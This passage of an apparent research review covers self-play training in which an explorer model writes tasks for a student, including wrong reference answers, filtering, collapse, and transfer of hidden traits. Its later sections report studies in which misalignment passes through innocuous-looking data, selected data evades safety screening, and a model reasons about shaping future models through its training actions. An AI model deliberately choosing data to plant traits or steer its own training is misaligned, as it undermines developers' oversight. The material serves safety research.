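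Using random whole numbers as reference answers did even more damage, leaving the model 6.7% to 27.8% below its starting accuracy. This does not fit well with the idea that answers the student seldom gives are nearly harmless. The damage may occur because GRPO gives a lone success in a group the largest possible advantage, so a lucky match strongly reinforces whatever reasoning came before it.

Human-written tasks have errors too. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset in which the model translates questions into database queries, and corrected 372. Across five models, training on the original tasks gave accuracy 5.7% to 12.1% lower than training on the corrected ones.

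SOAR's students improved even though most of their practice answers were wrong. But SOAR selected the practice questions by how much they improved the students' performance on problems with known answers, and the students also trained on those problems. Most training loops lack this safeguard and need another way to find wrong answers.

### Filtering by the student's own attempts

A common filter keeps a task only if the student reaches the reference answer at least once in several tries. Suppose an explorer writes 1,000 tasks:

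- 200 have wrong reference answers, which the student matches 1% of the time.
- 300 are correct but hard, and the student passes them 2% of the time.
- 500 are correct, and the student passes them half the time.

A task is kept if the student matches the reference answer in at least one of eight attempts. If each attempt matches with probability p, the task is kept with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸. The table shows the expected number of tasks kept under this rule and two variants.

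| Tasks | Written | At least one match in 8 | At least two matches in 8 | At least one match in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 15 | under 1 | 95 |
| Hard | 300 | 45 | 3 | 218 |
| Medium | 500 | 498 | 482 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 558 | 486 | 813 |
| Share with wrong answers | 20% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 12% |

The basic rule cuts the share of wrong answers from 20% to under 3%, but it also discards about 85% of the hard tasks. Requiring two matches removes nearly all the wrong answers and 99% of the hard tasks. Making 64 attempts keeps most of the hard tasks but lets in almost half of the wrong answers. No setting of the filter can separate the two groups well, because a student that matches 2% of the time looks much like one that matches 1% of the time. The filter in *SwS* had the same problem with real questions, removing many that the teacher had answered correctly.

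The loss is particularly unfortunate with a larger explorer, because hard, correct tasks are a large part of what it could add.

The example also assumes that the student rarely makes the explorer's mistake. If it makes the same mistake half the time, the filter keeps 199 of the 200 tasks with wrong answers. These make up 27% of the 742 remaining tasks, a larger share than before filtering. Filtering is then worse than not filtering, because it removes hard tasks but almost no wrong answers.

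### Mistakes that both models make

Zhu and Kang's experiment shows how a copy's mistakes can defeat this filter. They took the wrong answers from the same 7B model that they then trained. During training, the model's average reward was 149% higher with these answers than with correct ones. A filter that looked for matches would therefore have favoured the wrong answers.

Using a different model as the explorer should make shared mistakes less common. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much this helps when two models judge the same true or false statements. If the models wrongly accept a false statement with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept it is

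p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each model accepts 20% of false statements and their errors are independent, both accept 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, whereas halving both error rates while the correlation stays at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues calculated these two correlations by averaging over pairs of models from the same family and pairs from different families. They tested 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, and used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false statements on average, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another type, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families did not help.

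Other studies also find that models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they share a developer or architecture, or are similar in size. More accurate models also agree more often when they are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question on a test of Colombian law picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

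These tests exaggerate the problem for mathematics, where two models have to produce the same wrong number instead of picking one of a few options. They still suggest that the filtering example is too optimistic in assuming that the models make errors independently. That assumption is least realistic when the explorer is a copy of the student, at least until training makes the two models differ. Choosing an explorer from another model family is a sensible precaution, but a more accurate explorer or a check by a program would probably remove more errors.

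### R-Zero and answers by majority vote

Some loops have no outside source of answers at all. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one model and train them in turn. The student answers each of the explorer's questions ten times, and its most common answer becomes the reference answer. If a is the share of attempts that give this answer, the explorer's reward is

1 − 2|a − 0.5|,

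less a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half of the attempts agree. After training, the explorer writes 8,000 questions, and the loop keeps those on which between three and seven of the ten attempts agree. The student then trains on them with GRPO.

Dropping questions with very little agreement probably removes many ambiguous ones. But the upper limit on agreement also removes the questions with the most reliable answers, those on which eight or more attempts agree. The student already gives any remaining wrong answer in 30% to 70% of its attempts, so that answer is active in Yang and colleagues' sense.

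Huang and colleagues checked a 4B model's voted answers against GPT-4o's and, in a separate analysis, against Gemini's. They also tried using one set of weights for both roles. The table shows average scores on mathematics benchmarks, where the untrained model averaged 42.6.

| Round | Voted answers correct, by GPT-4o | Voted answers correct, by Gemini | Student's score | One model in both roles: voted answers correct, by Gemini | One model in both roles: score |
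|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 4 | not measured | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

The questions got harder. The first-round student agreed with GPT-4o on 59% of the first round's questions but only 47% of the third round's. As the questions got harder, the majority answer was wrong more often. GPT-4o and Gemini also make mistakes, and their estimates differ by 8 to 14 points, so the downward trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

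Wrong answers do not fully explain why the student eventually got worse. The 4B student was still improving in the third round, when Gemini judged fewer than half of its answers to be right. A 0.6B student began to decline after the first round, when 70.6% of its answers were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model also loses variety and reinforces its own biases when it trains only on its own output. The version with shared weights did worse on both measures, which they attribute to overconfidence when one model sets and answers the questions.

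### What caused collapse in *Survive or Collapse*

R-Zero does not show whether the bad questions or the unreliable rewards did the damage. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) vary the two separately. One model, Qwen3-4B-Base, acts as both explorer and student under different prompts. The explorer writes a short Python program and an input, and the student predicts what the program will print.

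The experiment has three switches:

- **The data gate.** When the gate is on, a program enters the training pool only if it runs without errors and prints the same thing twice. When it is off, any proposal in a readable format gets in.
- **The student's reward.** A grounded reward compares the student's answer with the program's real output. The alternative, an "intrinsic" reward, is the share of the student's 16 attempts that give the same answer, right or wrong.
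- **The explorer's reward.** The explorer earns more when the student fails. The grounded version judges failure by the real output, and the intrinsic version by the output that the explorer claimed.

Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a tiny programming language of 15 operations on whole numbers, in which a program cannot have more than one output. The table gives the student's final accuracy. Before training, the student's accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the small language.

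| Gate | Explorer's reward | Student's reward | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 71% | 61% |
| On | Grounded | Intrinsic | 67% | 63% |
| On | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Intrinsic | Grounded | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Grounded | Intrinsic | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, removing the gate destroyed the student's ability under every combination of rewards. With the gate on, the student learned almost as much when rewarded for agreeing with itself as when rewarded for matching the true outputs.

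Students with the intrinsic reward collapsed by learning to give the same answer every time. Within about 200 steps, their reward was close to the maximum of 1 and their accuracy was close to zero. This also happened in the small language, though less severely. Students with the grounded reward collapsed only in Python, where the explorer began to write programs whose output depended on things like random ordering or how decimals are displayed, so even the real output was no longer a meaningful answer. Such programs can't be written in the small language, and accuracy there stayed near its starting level.

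A better-informed explorer could speed up the collapse. When the gate was off and the student's reward was intrinsic, the Python student collapsed sooner with a grounded explorer than with an intrinsic one. Pu and colleagues suggest that the grounded explorer wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the student's attempts to settle on one answer. The evidence for this effect is weak. Each Python result comes from a single run, both runs ended near zero, and in the small language the student with the grounded explorer finished 20 points higher.

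A partial failure of the gate can also cause trouble. In another set of runs, both rewards were intrinsic and the gate let through a fixed share of the programs it should have rejected. When it let through 5%, the gap between the student's reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but its accuracy on test programs hardly changed. At 20%, the student still scored 65.1% on the test. At 40%, it scored 0.4%, but its average over a broader mixture of tests was still slightly above its starting level, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

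*Rate or Fate?* proves that, on a fixed set of tasks, learning becomes harmful when a check accepts bad work more often than good work. Pu and colleagues' gate always admitted valid programs, so it could reach this threshold only by letting through every bad program as well. Yet accuracy on the test programs collapsed when the gate let through 40% of bad programs. They conclude that self-play amplifies errors, since bad tasks change the model that writes the next ones. In their last experiment, they trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then let through 5% of the bad programs. At step 500 the student scored 48.1%, compared with 68.6% under the strict gate. The same 5% leak had made almost no difference when present from the start, so the outcome may vary a lot between runs.

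The strict gate prevented collapse, but it did not keep the student learning. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the explorer's proposals entered the pool, mainly because few were still suitably difficult. By then, the student was practising mostly on old tasks. A larger explorer might have kept proposing suitable tasks for longer, but Pu and colleagues used the same 4B model throughout.

The experiments make a good case for checking tasks before refining the form of the reward. But the gate runs every program, so the loop still depends on something outside the model. EXIF and Self-Challenging Agents can also test tasks against an environment. An explorer that writes mathematics problems in ordinary language has no equally simple way to check that each has exactly one answer.

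### A small amount of human data

When no program can check the explorer's tasks, human examples can at least keep them close to sensible ones. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds such examples to R-Zero. Its method, R-Few, uses 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions from the web. Each time the explorer writes a question, its prompt includes zero to five of these examples, chosen at random. The student trains on both the explorer's questions and the human ones, but only on those it solves 30% to 70% of the time.

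| Training | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with about 2,300 human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with about 11,600 human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE, which bases its questions on documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner, trained on all 232,000 examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

These figures are averages over nine benchmarks in mathematics and other subjects. With 5% of the examples, the 8B student did about as well as one trained on all of them, though the 4B student remained 3.6 points behind. SPICE, which uses documents instead of human-written questions, did about as well as R-Few, so documents may serve as an anchor too.

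The human examples also made the questions more stable. In R-Zero, a measure of the variety of word pairs fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It then recovered, but only because the questions had become extremely long. With R-Few, variety and length stayed fairly constant while the questions got harder. Yu and colleagues don't report whether the reference answers became more accurate, so the examples may have stabilized the questions without preventing wrong answers.

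It is also unclear how much of the higher score comes from a better explorer, because R-Few's student practises on the human questions directly and none of the baselines trains on the 11,600 examples alone. But when the explorer was not trained, the 8B student's average fell from 71.0 to 68.0 in mathematics and from 38.9 to 37.4 in other subjects.

Human examples can point the explorer to areas it would otherwise neglect. When Yu and colleagues took the examples from a single subject, the student usually improved most in that subject. Mathematics examples helped more widely, and some gains transferred between mathematics and physics and between business and economics. A few examples from each important subject may therefore help more than many from one, but somebody has to know which subjects are missing.

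### What a larger explorer changes

A larger explorer probably writes fewer invalid tasks, as Socratic-Zero's comparison of question writers suggested. That comparison is the closest thing to a direct measurement, but it does not show how many of the errors an 8B student would have caught.

The advantage may shrink if the explorer's reward pushes it towards harder tasks. Huang and colleagues ran R-Zero with models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Between the first round and the fourth, the share of voted answers that were correct fell from 70.6% to 44.0% for the smallest model, from 69.4% to 45.2% for the middle one and from 71.0% to 42.2% for the largest. The larger models were no more reliable, presumably because each explorer and student were working at the limit of their own ability. Explorer and student were always the same size, so the result does not show what would happen with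 a large explorer and a small student.

A larger model's errors may be harder to find. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models, most with 2 to 72 billion parameters, solve problems and judge each other's solutions without seeing the correct answers. The better a model was at solving the problems, the less often the others detected its mistakes. Better solvers were generally better judges too, but on the hardest problems even a strong judge might be of little use.

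The share of tasks that reach the student as undetected errors is the share that are invalid multiplied by the share of those that the filter misses. If a small explorer gets 10% of its tasks wrong and the student catches 80% of the errors, 2% of all tasks are undetected errors. If a large explorer gets only 5% wrong but the student catches half, the figure is 2.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a more accurate explorer could pass on more errors.

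The effect may be smaller in practice for two reasons. First, Zhou and colleagues let the judges read the solutions, and a wrong solution from a strong model may be more convincing. A student that attempts the task without seeing the explorer's solution cannot be misled this way, although it will still reject many hard tasks. Second, judging may take less ability than solving. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems and judged steps correctly more often than they had written correct steps. But these were strong models judging their own work, and a much smaller student might not do as well.

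## Whether biases and unwanted traits pass from explorer to student

An explorer can write valid tasks with correct answers and still have a trait unwanted in the student, such as prejudice, rudeness or a tendency to take shortcuts. Whether the student acquires the trait depends on what it learns from.

| What the student gets from the explorer | Example | What could carry a trait |
|---|---|---|
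| Answers to imitate | EXIF, where the student copies the explorer's recorded actions | Every word or action, and in distillation the probabilities of words that nobody wrote |
| Verdicts on its own attempts | Proposer-Agent-Evaluator, where one model both proposes tasks and judges the results | Which attempts earn a reward |
| Questions only | Self-play bug repair, where a project's own tests judge the repairs | Which tasks the explorer sets, and how it words them |

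Most of the research concerns imitation. Much of it uses traits that the researchers planted, because these are easier to measure than traits a model already has.

### Traits hidden in unrelated answers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a trait from data that has no apparent connection with it. They called this subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, follow the original design, which has three stages:

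1. A standing instruction gives a model a trait, such as loving cats. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher responds to requests that have nothing to do with the trait, usually by continuing sequences of numbers. A filter removes any output that refers to the trait.
3. A fresh copy of the original model learns to reproduce about 10,000 of these outputs without seeing the instruction. It then answers 50 questions such as what its favourite animal is.

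The effect can be large. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a 7B Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to such questions. After it was trained on numbers from a copy of itself that favored wolves, that share rose to as much as 50.4%.

More consequential traits can pass in the same way. Cloud and colleagues found that students inherited misalignment, meaning harmful or deceptive tendencies, from a misaligned teacher's numbers, code and written reasoning. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports that a habit of favouring one answer letter in multiple-choice questions passed to students in seven of eight models, with shifts from under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a skill can pass too. A version of a 35B Qwen model that was better at counting letters wrote answers to general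 instructions, and copies of the ordinary model trained on these answers improved at counting letters by 16.8 points in one setup and 32.5 in another. A control student trained on the ordinary model's answers did not improve.

### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same weights. A simplified version takes only a few lines. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change δ, which came from a training step towards the trait. Let J be the matrix that shows how much each output changes when each weight changes, for whatever inputs the training uses. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

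ηJᵀJδ,

where η is the learning rate. The part of this change that points along δ is proportional to

δᵀJᵀJδ = ‖Jδ‖²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, and towards the trait, even if the inputs are only requests for numbers. The exception is when the trait has no effect at all on the teacher's outputs for those inputs, and then the student doesn't move.

If the two models start from different weights, their matrices differ and the product no longer has to be positive, so the theorem gives no reason to expect transfer. The theorem also covers only one small training step, whereas real training takes thousands.

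Blank and colleagues found a more concrete mechanism. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and the student learns to shift its own activity in nearly the same direction. When they removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost all the transfer disappeared. The mechanism also helps explain why models differ. Pushing an OLMo model along its own direction for a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen model with the same trait wrote.

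Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small set of added weights, called a low-rank adapter, but not when they trained all the weights. But Feng found it with adapters of every size and with full training (*Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank, Given the Right Learning Rate and Enough Data*, 2026). Tang, Anand and Paulo also observed it when training every weight of a small model (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026). Nief and colleagues' negative result therefore seems to depend on the training settings, and developers can't rely on full training to prevent transfer.

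### Teachers and students with different weights

The first experiments, by Cloud and colleagues and in *Beyond Owls*, found no transfer between different models. *Beyond Owls* tested whether the letter-counting skill would pass from Qwen to a 30B Nemotron model. Nemotron scored 9.5% after training on the skilled teacher's answers and 9.3% after training on the ordinary model's. It could learn the skill, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

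Tang and colleagues searched more thoroughly and did find transfer. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of small research models that come in versions with different starting weights or training data. Teachers with a favourite animal wrote numbers, and the researchers trained many students on them under a range of settings. They counted the students that named the animal with a higher probability than any control student. The last column gives the median increase in probability among those students alone.

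| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of 160 and 410 million parameters | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
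| OLMo, same starting weights, different training data | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different starting weights, same training data | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore does not require shared starting weights, though it was by far the strongest and most frequent when teacher and student were the same model. Between Pythia models that had seen their training data in different orders, sharing starting weights still helped transfer a great deal, but between OLMo models with different training data it made no clear difference. Some of the larger effects between Pythia models appeared only after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability, which a developer would probably notice.

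Token probabilities carry traits more readily than text does. With on-policy distillation, the preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including some from different families. In 13 of the pairs, the student picked up the preference more strongly from the other model than from a teacher based on its own. The smallest Pythia model passed the preference to every larger one tested, up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. This is mildly reassuring about large explorers, but the result covers only one model family and one preference.

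Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested a more serious trait, misalignment, in models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They misaligned a teacher on one kind of task, such as giving medical advice, then used harmless prompts to train a student from the same original weights. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to them. Misalignment still passed to the student this way, and more strongly than when the student imitated the teacher's text.

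### What this means for copies and larger models

An unchanged copy of the student has no trait that the student lacks, so it has nothing new to pass on. It becomes a risk once a special prompt or its own training changes it, because it then differs slightly from the weights it shared with the student, as in the theorem.

Punjwani and Goldblum's novelty-seeking explorers fit this description, and damage to them may be more harmful than the two researchers argued. The students started from the same weights as the explorers and imitated their solutions, so some of the damage could have passed to the students. The researchers' tests of general abilities didn't show any, perhaps because the researchers kept only short, correct solutions and then trained each student on its own attempts. Those tests would not have detected a change in preferences or manner.

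A larger explorer has a different number of weights from the student, so the two cannot share a starting point, even if they belong to the same model family. Hidden signals in the explorer's text should therefore be weaker than those in text from an altered copy of the student. However, even without shared weights, a student that imitates a large model's answers also learns their visible traits, including their tone, assumptions and omissions.

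### Social bias in a model's own data

Even if the explorer is a copy of the student and has no new biases to pass on, it could strengthen a bias the student already has. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*. The model wrote short biographies of people in six professions. Some prompts invited stereotypes, and a neutral one did not mention gender. The researchers mixed these biographies with real ones, so that the synthetic ones made up 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of 3,600 examples, and then trained the same model on the mixture.

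After training on synthetic data, the model was better at identifying men's professions from their biographies and worse at identifying women's, regardless of the type or amount of data. It also recommended higher salaries for both sexes than before, but the increase was larger for men.

The bias also grew over repeated rounds. In each round, the model generated half of the data under the neutral prompt. Recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, and accuracy at identifying professions eventually declined for everyone. Under the neutral prompt, the model wrote more biographies of women than of men in five of the six professions, so a shortage of women in the synthetic data does not explain this. Balancing how often each group appears in a set of generated tasks may therefore not be enough to prevent bias.

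A larger experiment with GPT-4o-mini gave the opposite result. When Li and colleagues replaced half of 89,600 real biographies with synthetic ones, the model recommended lower salaries for men and higher salaries for women than before. They suggest that earlier fairness training had made the model favour women, and that training on its own data strengthened this tendency. If so, developers have to measure each model's bias rather than assume it follows familiar stereotypes.

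Li and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **A warning** before each synthetic text that it might be biased worked best for simple biases and for classification.
- **Masking** words that identify a group helped most when only 5% of the data was synthetic.
- **An extra training objective** that made synthetic and real examples look alike inside the model suited broad classification better than fine-grained recommendations.

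None of them worked across all tasks and types of bias. The study also concerns models that learn from their own output and does not test whether a larger model would pass its biases to a smaller one.

### Teacher hacking

A student can also become worse by imitating a teacher too closely. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) use the term "teacher hacking" for when a student keeps getting closer to the teacher but moves away from the truth that the teacher only approximates. Unlike ordinary overfitting, this pattern appears even on prompts the student has never seen.

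Distance from the truth normally can't be measured, so the experiments used a third model, the "oracle", to stand in for the truth. The oracle had 3 billion parameters, and the teachers and students had between 77 million and 800 million. In the main experiment, on summarizing news articles, an 800-million-parameter teacher and a 250-million-parameter student both trained on 25,000 of the oracle's summaries. The student then learned to match the teacher's token probabilities on 200,000 more articles, in 50 passes.

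When the student trained on the same stored summaries in every pass, its distance from the teacher kept falling, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. The rise did not occur when either the teacher or the student wrote new summaries for each pass, or when training stopped after one to three passes. Because the problem required many passes over fixed text, repetition may have contributed as much as the teacher's flaws.

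The amount of hacking also depended on variety. It increased when the same total number of summaries came from a fifth as many articles, with five summaries of each. Writing two or three summaries of every article reduced it. Tiapkin and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no oracle. The student's distance from the teacher normally shrinks along a smooth power-law curve, and hacking coincided with deviations from it.

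Methods such as Ask to Distill should be fairly safe from this problem, because the student writes its own responses and trains on each question only a few times. An explorer that keeps writing the same kind of question, as SOAR's difficulty-rewarded explorers did, would bring back some of the risk. These results do not show that students avoid a teacher's biases, since a student that matches its teacher perfectly has all of the teacher's faults, even if it never exploits them.

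### Learning from the explorer's verdicts

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a judge's preferences can pass to a student that learns only from rewards and never sees the judge's writing. The students, a 1B Llama model and a 1.7B Qwen model, wrote lists of numbers or invented words. For each student, a copy of the same model, made to prefer a particular animal, scored the lists, and the researchers used GRPO to train the student on those scores for 80 steps. To separate the effect of the preference from other effects of training, they also trained a second student with the same starting weights under a judge that preferred a different animal.

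They repeated this for 48 combinations of student, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals. Two combinations produced too many invalid lists to use. In 17 of the other 46, the two students' preferences moved apart in the direction of their judges' preferences. The effects were small. In those 17, the relative odds of the two animals' names differed by 2% to 18% between the two students. Sampled answers to questions about animals hardly changed.

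The judges' preference accounted for only a few per cent of the variation in the rewards, since both judges mostly favoured the same lists. But when Kim and Choi removed just that part from the rewards in two combinations, the transfer disappeared, which is good evidence that the preference caused it.

No transfer was detected with judges from the other model family, or in 16 combinations with judges of 8 billion parameters, some of which came from the student's own family. The larger judges' preferences showed in their scores, but the lists these judges favoured were not the ones that would have influenced the student.

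Six of twelve combinations with judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers showed transfer at the end of training, though in two of the six the student moved away from the judge's disposition. A judge that favored harshness had the largest effect, making the Qwen student more likely to describe itself as harsh. The choices implied by the students' probabilities changed by at most one percentage point.

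The experiment gave the judge unusually fine control because the judge's score was the probability it assigned to the student's text, which contains far more information than a mark of right or wrong. A judge that compares final answers in mathematics has little opportunity to reward anything else. The risk is greater for open-ended tasks, where the judge rates quality. The influence can also be visible in those tasks, as it was in the unwanted Python answers in Language Self-Play.

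### Training only on the explorer's questions

When the student writes its own attempts and a program marks them, the explorer affects the student only by choosing the tasks. None of these experiments tests whether a trait can pass in this way. This matters when choosing an explorer, because if a developer gets the answers and marks from elsewhere, the choice of tasks is the only way the explorer could pass on a trait.

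An explorer's traits may have few ways to reach the student. GRPO changes the probability of the student's responses and does not train it to reproduce the questions, so the student would not directly learn a preference hidden in their wording. But the choice of questions shapes the student's abilities, as R-Few's single-subject examples showed. Similarly, an explorer that wrote only sales tasks for a shopping agent might produce a pushy assistant, even if every task had a fair and accurate check.

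The nearest evidence is *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026), which showed that choosing among existing data can instil a trait. The researchers started with prompts that each had a better and a worse answer. They instructed a model to respond in Spanish, used it to score the examples, and kept those where the instruction made the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The examples contained no Spanish, but a student trained on the selected ones responded in Spanish. Each example is only slightly associated with the trait, and the effect adds up over thousands of them. The method also worked for misalignment and across model families, so different starting weights do not prevent it.

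That is a warning for anyone who lets a model select training data. It is weaker evidence about whether questions alone pass on traits, because the student also learned from the answers. The experiments by Askin and colleagues have the same limitation. When they changed the prompts but kept the same misaligned teacher, the amount of misalignment the student inherited changed, while the teacher determined the kinds of task on which it appeared. Prompts can therefore amplify or weaken a trait that comes from the model supplying the answers.

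The teacher didn't intend to pass on any of these traits. But an explorer that understood its role could in principle choose tasks to influence the student. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Apollo Research, October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions during training will shape future models. GLM-5.3 was not acting as an explorer, and the report doesn't show that a model would choose tasks this way.

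### Safeguards

Review works best for faults that are visible in a single task, such as stereotypes or a hostile tone, or in a summary of what the tasks cover, such as a missing subject. Reviewers have little chance of finding a preference in a list of numbers or in a selection of ordinary examples. Automatic screening has the same weakness. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) found that generated training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

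Checking answers with a program protects the student from a biased judge, because the explorer no longer decides which attempts earn a reward. This helps much less if the student imitates the explorer's solutions, because a correct solution can still pass on the explorer's traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found transfer through reasoning on school mathematics problems and through Python code. It is safer for the student to write its own solutions and for the program to mark them.

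Kim and Choi's results with judges and most of Tang and colleagues' results suggest that using explorers from several model families should weaken hidden signals. It would also dilute the habits of any one model. But it would not protect against biases that the families share, and Aden-Ali and colleagues found an effect that carries over from one family to another. None of these studies tested whether training a student on tasks from several families weakens the traits it inherits.

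The most direct safeguard is to test the student for the explorer's known faults, though a careless test could miss them. In the wolf experiment by Nief and colleagues, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same standing instruction as training, but in only 12.9% when the test left it out. Developers should therefore test under both training conditions and conditions of use. They should also test for related traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* reports that related traits moved together in all 30 conditions it examined, so a student whose teacher favors one city may come to prefer similar cities too.

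A developer cannot predict what an explorer will pass on just from knowing its faults. Tang and colleagues gave teachers the same preference through differently arranged documents, and found that teachers with about equally strong preferences had quite different effects on their students. To check whether a suspected trait has passed on, the developer can train a second student in the same way on tasks from an explorer without that trait, then compare the two students.

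Some newer methods look for traits before or during training. Kim and Choi used the judge's scores and the student's responses to estimate in advance whether a disposition would transfer. They correctly predicted which three of their twelve combinations would show no change and the direction in which the other nine would initially move. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) recovers a written description of the trait from the training data, and this worked on data selected by Aden-Ali and colleagues' method. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a way to identify and block hidden traits without lowering performance on the task. In all three cases the researchers had planted the traits themselves, so the results don't show whether the methods would work on an explorer with unknown faults.
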